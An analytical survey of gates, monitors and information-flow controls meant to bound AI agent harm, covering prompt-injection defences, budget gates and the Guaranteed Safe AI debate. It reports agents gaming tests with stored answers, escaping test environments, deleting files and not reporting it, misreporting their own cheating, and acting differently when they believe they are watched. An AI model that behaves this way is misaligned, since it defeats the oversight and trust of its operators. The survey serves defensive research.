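The same email can be harmless or harmful depending on where its contents came from. For example, an agent may send an outsider a summary of a public report, but not of a confidential file. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records messages, tool calls and results in a graph of what may have influenced what. Before each tool call, a monitor checks the graph against rules written in Datalog, a query language whose evaluation always finishes with a single answer. One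 rule blocks any email to an outsider that depends on both untrusted input and secret data.

The monitor blocks every call the rules deny, provided every relevant call passes through it and the graph records every relevant influence. Palumbo and colleagues also use a language model to translate written policies into Datalog, but they don't guarantee that the translation is correct.

On AgentDojo, adding this monitor to a defence that relied only on prompting cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also cut the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 83.7% to 62.5%. One likely reason is that the graph treats everything a model writes as depending on its entire conversation, so one untrusted document affects every later call. In a customer-service test with airline rules, however, task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. The monitor explains each refusal, so the agent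 can correct its mistake.

CaMeL uses two language models to reduce the spread of untrusted influence. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), one model plans from the user's request alone, while the other reads untrusted data but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks every tool call against security policies.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, point out that CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is complete, and they found gaps in the tracking. Their alternative is LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Every value carries a label that says whether it is secret, untrusted, both or neither, and any result computed from labelled values inherits their labels. The conversation with the model and any code the model writes also inherit labels.

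Their main theorem is a form of *noninterference*. Choose which labels an observer may see, and take two starting situations that differ only in data the observer may not see. Let μ(x) and ν(x) be the probabilities that the observer sees outcome x in each situation. Then there are numbers ω(x), adding up to at most 1, such that

μ(x) ≤ ω(x) and ν(x) ≤ ω(x) for every outcome x.

If the program always finishes, μ and ν each add up to 1, so both equal ω and the observer learns nothing. Runs that never finish, or that a label check stops, have no outcome and can reveal a little. If 2% of runs have no outcome in one situation and 4% in the other, the probability of any event the observer can see differs by at most 3 percentage points.

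The proof uses a hypothetical second interpreter that skips any computation as soon as it depends on hidden data. This interpreter finishes at least as often as the real one and behaves identically in both situations, so its outcome probabilities can serve as ω.

The theorem's guarantee covers payments as well as secrets. Except in runs that do not finish, trusted values have the same probabilities whether or not a web page contains hidden instructions. If the payment tool accepts only trusted values, the hidden instructions may stop a payment but cannot redirect it. This holds whatever the model writes, as long as each response depends only on the conversation and chance.

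Garby and colleagues proved the theorem in Lean for the same interpreter that calls the model, except for a small part that sends the network request. Developers still have to label data sources correctly and put checks in front of sensitive tools. The proof also treats the tools as part of the program, but a real bank's software is outside the program.

Some legitimate tasks, such as paying a bill according to a file, need untrusted data. LLMbda therefore has an *endorse* command, which relabels an untrusted value as trusted. A second theorem shows that endorsing a value cannot leak secrets, but an attacker may still influence what the agent does with that value.

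Garby and colleagues tested an agent called Randori on AgentDojo's banking tasks, running every combination of 16 tasks, 9 attacks and 3 models three times. The attack succeeded in only 2 of the 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment based on a file's contents, which the attacker had replaced. Removing the endorse command blocks this attack but also prevents the agent from completing the user's task.

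The test was easier than the full count suggests. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed tools that the agent's plan would never use, so planning before reading untrusted data was enough to stop it. The other 47 combinations account for 423 runs, including both successful attacks.

The table compares the share of banking tasks completed without an attack. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL themselves.

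| Model | Randori, checks on | CaMeL, policies off | CaMeL, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 67% | 38% |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 65% | 71% | 38% |

With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, so the systems differ mainly in how many tasks they completed. There were only 16 tasks, so the margins of error are about 20 percentage points or more. Randori enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies, and its endorse command permits flows that CaMeL forbids. The results suggest that explicit exceptions can recover much of the lost usefulness, but they do not isolate the effect of having a proof.

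### Checks at different times

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single layer of checks can make an agent safe, because the necessary facts become available at different times. Suppose a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms. A check before the robot leaves can compare the plan with patients' rest hours. Detecting that a room is closed for a medical procedure requires current sensor data, and the robot's speed can be checked only while it is moving.

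One proposed design has three separately certified layers, each of which relies on the one before. If each layer has a 99% chance of working given that the earlier ones did, all three work about 97% of the time. Estimating such probabilities from an agent's runs is an open problem, partly because successive steps are not independent.

Their own formal result requires checks at different times, but it allows one program to run all three in turn. MENTOR and the monitor by Palumbo and colleagues already repeat their checks before each tool call, using the latest results. If a robot's call "go to room 12" were approved, a controller would still have to check the robot's speed and distance from people many times a second.

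## The argument for bounding agent harm this way, premise by premise

A gate can limit the harm an AI agent does even if nobody understands the model inside it, but the argument for this has five premises:

1. Every consequential action passes a gate.
2. Somebody can write the harm down as a checkable rule or a priced cost.
3. The gate observes enough to judge each action.
4. A safe fallback is always available.
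5. The bound survives many steps and several agents.

If all five premises hold, harm stays within the bound whatever the model does. Any harmful action would have to go through the gate, which would detect and block it, and the fallback would take over safely. None of the premises concerns the model's training or intentions, so the conclusion also holds for a malicious model. How nearly the premises hold depends heavily on the agent's job.

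### An agent that buys cloud machines

Suppose a company lets an agent buy computing time. A machine costs $1 an hour, or $300 for the rest of a 30-day month, however much of the month is left. The agent reads the project's plans and forecasts how many hours the project will need each machine. This is ski rental with B = 300, so the scaffold can use the earlier rule with λ = 1/2. The scaffold reserves the machine at the start of hour 150 if the forecast is at least 300 hours, and at the start of hour 600 otherwise.

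| Forecast | Hours needed | Cost | Lowest possible cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 720 | $449 | $300 | 1.50 |
| Long | 150 | $449 | $150 | 2.99 |
| Short | 100 | $100 | $100 | 1.00 |
| Short | 720 | $899 | $300 | 3.00 |

The company never pays more than three times the optimum for a machine, even if an attacker writes the forecasts. But this guarantee covers only the choice between renting and reserving, not how many machines to run. Zhao and colleagues describe an autoscaler (a program that adds and removes machines) that buys too many after the workload changes. If the agent starts 1,000 machines when 10 would be enough, the rule treats all 1,000 as needed.

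A budget gate covers that case. Suppose the budget is $20,000 a month and no machine can cost more than $899. The gate sets aside $899 before it lets the agent start a machine, and releases whatever is unspent when the machine stops. It therefore allows at most 22 machines at a time, and the month's spending cannot exceed $20,000. A gate that checked only whether any money was left could allow thousands of machines on the first day. It would then have to switch them off to stay within the budget, perhaps while customers were using them.

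The premises seem to hold here. Only the scaffold has the payment details, the harm is measured in dollars, and the meter shows what the company has spent. But the bound limits only spending. One machine can send a lot of spam in an hour, and refusing a twenty-third machine on the busiest day of the year may take the company's shop offline.

### Actions that bypass the gate

If an agent has only a few tools, making every action pass a gate is ordinary software engineering. Engineers keep the passwords and payment keys in the scaffold, so the model can only make requests. The theorem by Wan and colleagues also depends on every action passing the gate.

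Gating an agent's actions is much harder if the agent writes and runs its own programs. The gate checks one tool call, "run this script", but the script may take many actions. Engineers can also misjudge which calls are consequential. For example, they may not realize that opening a web page can leak text from a confidential file, because the page's address can contain that text and the request sends the address to whoever runs the site.

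One could object that companies want agents that can use a whole computer, which gives an agent too many ways out to guard. Recent events support this. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the EU may soon investigate both companies over agents that left test environments and hacked Hugging Face and three other firms.

Those incidents show that the premise was false in those environments, but not that it can't be made true. Engineers can run the agent's scripts on an isolated machine with no network access and put the gate at its boundary, where only a few kinds of request need to cross. Whether that boundary holds depends on ordinary code and hardware. The drawback is that the agent can no longer look up documentation or install software without asking.

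### Code that passes the tests

Suppose a company asks an agent to speed up a function that calculates delivery charges. The gate accepts any program that runs faster and passes all 200 tests. The agent submits one that stores the 200 expected answers and returns zero for every other order. This program meets both conditions, so the gate accepts it, and most customers are no longer charged for delivery.

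Agents cheat at very different rates. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the security startup Gray Swan, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, and lists Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that rates on the same test ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

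A low rate is good, but it doesn't bound harm. If real work resembled the scenarios, an agent with a rate of 0.8% would still cheat in about eight of every 1,000 runs, and the rate doesn't limit the damage in any of them. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a warning from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that the consequences could grow with capability even if the cheating rate stays constant. A gate with a complete rule would give the same guarantee for the best and worst models in Gray Swan's test, though it would let through far less work from the worst.

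A better rule can still miss harms that nobody thought to forbid. For delivery charges, the gate could use the old function as the specification and require a proof that the new program returns the same charge for every possible order. The table of stored answers would fail that test. But a program that passes could also copy every customer's address to a public folder. The company can forbid that only once somebody has thought of it. Koomullil's gate missed a third of the planted unsafe actions for the same reason.

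Many requests, such as "make the checkout page easier to use", have no old function to compare with. A price can sometimes replace a missing rule. The company could charge the agent $50 for each minute the page is down and withdraw its access when the total reaches $500. This works for downtime, which companies already price, but it does not help with a harm that nobody has thought to measure.

### Advice in free text

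Suppose someone asks an agent with no tools whether to stop taking a blood-pressure drug that makes them dizzy. The agent only writes text, and the person decides what to do.

The gate could check every factual claim against the drug's leaflet. But "many people stop this drug without any problem" might be true and still lead this person to stop taking it and have a stroke. Zhao and colleagues note that free text has no standard measure of error, so somebody would have to define one for this task and quantify the harm of a bad decision.

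Under the strict definitions in Panigrahy and Sharan's *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, a system cannot be accurate, be trusted and always match human ability. The paper defines an accurate system as one that never makes a false claim but may decline to answer, and trust as the assumption that the system is accurate. Accuracy alone is still possible, since a system that always declines to answer is accurate.

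Designers can recover a bound by restricting what the agent may write. For example, it could choose among 20 answers written by pharmacists, such as "speak to your doctor before changing the dose". The gate only has to check that the answer is on the list, and the pharmacists can work out in advance which answer would do the most harm to which patient. This makes the agent less useful, because most people's questions do not fit 20 answers.

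Alternatively, the person can act as the scaffold. The ski-rental rule protects a skier from a bad forecast, however convincing, only as long as the skier follows the rule, and a persuasive agent may talk the skier out of following it.

### What the gate can see

A gate around a purchasing agent receives a request to pay a known supplier $4,000 for 80 chairs. The payment is correct if the chairs have arrived, but the company may lose the money if they haven't. When the gate's records look the same in both cases, the limit that Wan and colleagues proved implies that the chance of wrongly paying plus the chance of wrongly refusing is at least 100%.

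Asking an agent whether it misbehaved is unreliable. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that five leading models all took banned shortcuts in AISI's cybersecurity tests. When asked afterwards, they said that doing so was wrong less than half the time. Using another model as a monitor helps only partly. AISI treats its measured cheating rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases.

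An agent's statements before it acts can be just as misleading. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) asked agents to delete a patient's record "just for fun". One refused, calling the request unethical and illegal, then read the database several times and tried to run code that would remove the record. The study used older models, such as GPT-4o, and only four tasks, so it shows that this can happen but not how often current agents do it.

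An agent's test record is also weak evidence. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick and tentative experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs in one environment, but in only 7% when told in the prompt that the environment was part of a benchmark.

The gate should therefore evaluate the tool call itself, using facts from sources the agent cannot alter, such as the warehouse's delivery scanner. If there is no such source, the company can look for an action that is acceptable whether or not the goods have been delivered. It could pay the $4,000 into an escrow account that releases the money when the warehouse confirms delivery.

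A more theoretical objection is that no gate could judge every program an agent might write, because computability theory shows that no algorithm can predict what all programs will do. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, answers that particular programs can still be predictable, such as one that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. A gate can admit the programs it can verify and refuse the rest. It could accept only scripts that go once through a fixed list and call approved functions. The objection is therefore about usefulness, since such a gate would also block many harmless scripts.

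### When stopping does harm

Declining to buy a machine is usually safe, but some systems need constant adjustment. Suppose an agent schedules power stations, and demand rises from 30 to 33 gigawatts between five and six in the evening. If the gate blocks every proposal, output stays at 30 gigawatts, so by six the grid is 3 gigawatts short and some districts lose power.

The operator needs a fallback that can run the grid, such as a conventional control program with 3 gigawatts of reserve. The gate would then admit only schedules that leave this reserve intact. The reserve costs money every evening, even when the agent does well. The agent can also force the fallback to run by proposing only inadmissible schedules. If the conventional program uses $2,000 more fuel an hour than a good schedule would, a bad agent can cost $48,000 a day until somebody replaces it, and the bound has to include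 that cost.

The choice of fallback also affects how people measure harm. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 thesis for a British research programme, suggests limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. This avoids using a ratio to the optimum, which is undefined when the optimum is zero. For the grid, though, doing nothing makes a blackout almost certain, so an agent that caused one every other evening would look like an improvement. Comparing the agent with the conventional program would make more sense.

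Stopping halfway can be worse than finishing or never starting. Suppose an agent moves $500 between accounts with one call to withdraw and another to deposit. If the gate blocks the deposit, the money is in neither account. Databases handle this with transactions, groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. A gate can similarly check the whole transfer as one action.

Undoing the action is a sufficient fallback for many mistakes. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, 17.2% of which involve destructive actions. A language model rated the harm as negligible or recoverable in 78.8% of all the complaints and as irreversible or critical in 3.4%. Nobody has verified the reports, and they can't be used to estimate how often agents fail, because most uneventful runs go unreported. Still, restoring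 a backup would probably not have fixed the 121 cases rated irreversible or critical, so a gate would have had to block those actions beforehand.

### Many steps and several agents

A rule that works for one action can fail over thousands of them. Even if no reply may contain more than ten customer records, an agent can send out 100,000 records in 10,000 replies. The gate has to count records over the whole period, as the budget gate counts dollars.

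The agent that buys cloud machines can exploit the same kind of gap. Suppose it always forecasts a long job, stops each machine after 150 hours, just after the scaffold has reserved it, and then asks for a new one. Four such machines cost $449 each, and a fifth runs for the last 120 hours of the month for $120, for a total of $1,916. Each machine costs less than three times its own optimum, but the company has paid 6.4 times the $300 that one reserved machine would have cost. The scaffold can prevent this by reusing reserved machines and counting hours per job. Even if it doesn't, the budget gate limits the loss, because it counts all spending.

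Several agents have to share one count, because ten agents with separate budgets of $20,000 each can spend $200,000. Even a shared budget can be exceeded if two requests arrive together and the gate approves both against the same remaining $899. To prevent this, the gate has to check the balance and set the money aside in one indivisible step.

Shared counters work for money and records, but a failure rate measured on one agent may not carry over to a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among those who saw that a teammate had cheated and had the work accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with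 2% of the others.

A calculation that treats the agents' failures as independent would therefore be badly wrong. A worst-case bound still holds, because it already allows every agent to cheat at once. In Vaid's results, 34% of the agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, so it seems wise for whoever builds the gate to keep rejected work out of the record that other agents read.

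Messages between agents are a further difficulty. Bensalem and colleagues point out that their design checks a plan against one person's wishes and certifies nothing about what agents tell each other. They propose an extra layer that traces every instruction back to a verified human. That would stop an agent from inventing instructions, but a false report could still mislead other agents. Limits on costs and team behaviour also raise the problems of combination described earlier.

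### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out a more general version of this approach. It calls an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee produced from three components: a *world model* that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* that states what is acceptable, and a *verifier* that shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability that the system violates the specification. The world model may leave out details, but it should cover every effect relevant to the specification and err on the side of caution.

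The world model can be little more than a price list and a meter for the agent that buys cloud machines, but for the agent that gives medical advice, it would have to predict how a patient reacts to what the agent says.

Critics concentrate on the world model. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that the framework only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. It recommends spending the time on threat modelling instead, working out directly what could go wrong. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, adds that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, engineers could rarely measure a system's starting state accurately enough to prove much about the real world.

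These objections are strong for an agent that designs drugs and much weaker for one that moves files, because people wrote the rules of the file system. Between these cases, a partial model can be enough for part of the job. Without modelling the patient's body, engineers can prove that a morphine pump never delivers more than a set dose per hour, but they need medical evidence to choose that dose. Threat modelling is also less of an alternative than the talk implies, since writing a specification requires a list of harms, which threat modelling can provide.

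The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice has changed its plans. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started its Safeguarded AI programme partly to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeepers". Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that timely international agreement has become less likely and that AI has advanced faster than expected. The programme moved £18 million from training specialised models to tools for modelling and proof. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has £59 million in backing and is spending £22 million of it on eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents. It cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems.

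ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI progress and the urgency of cybersecurity, and does not claim that the original mathematics failed. The new focus suits the method because software is easier to specify than a supply chain or a clinical trial. Ammann expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. Easier proofs would therefore help least with the drug adviser, because nobody has a good specification for it.

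### Several layers of probabilistic guarantees

For the three-layer design described in the last section, Bensalem and colleagues also give a bound that needs only each layer's own success rate. If the layers meet their guarantees with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the chance that all three do is at least

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2,

however their failures are related. Three layers at 99% give at least 97%. If their failures always coincide, the figure is 99%. More layers don't push it higher, because each one checks something the others cannot, so a strong layer never makes up for a weak one.

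These guarantees are weaker than the argument at the start of this section requires. Bensalem and colleagues state that if a company replaces the language model, it must estimate the probabilities again from new runs. A layer that worked 99% of the time with one model might work far less often with another. The guarantees therefore limit harm only for a particular model in particular conditions, much like the statistical guarantees for learned optimizers.

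They defend this by arguing that certainty about the whole system is unattainable because language models behave randomly and sensors are noisy. Sensor noise is a good reason. Model randomness is a weaker one, because a gate that checks every tool call can treat a random call like any other. A layer that judges whether a plan matches what the user meant does have to estimate, because no exact check for that exists.

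The proposal for imperfect conditions resembles smoothness. If an assumption fails by a small amount, the guarantee should weaken in proportion instead of disappearing. This is easy to state for a speed limit, because a robot can exceed it by 1% or by 50%. But nobody has a suitable measure of distance between instructions in ordinary language. "Go to room 12" and "go to room 21" differ only in the order of two digits, but the second could send the robot into a room where a patient is asleep.
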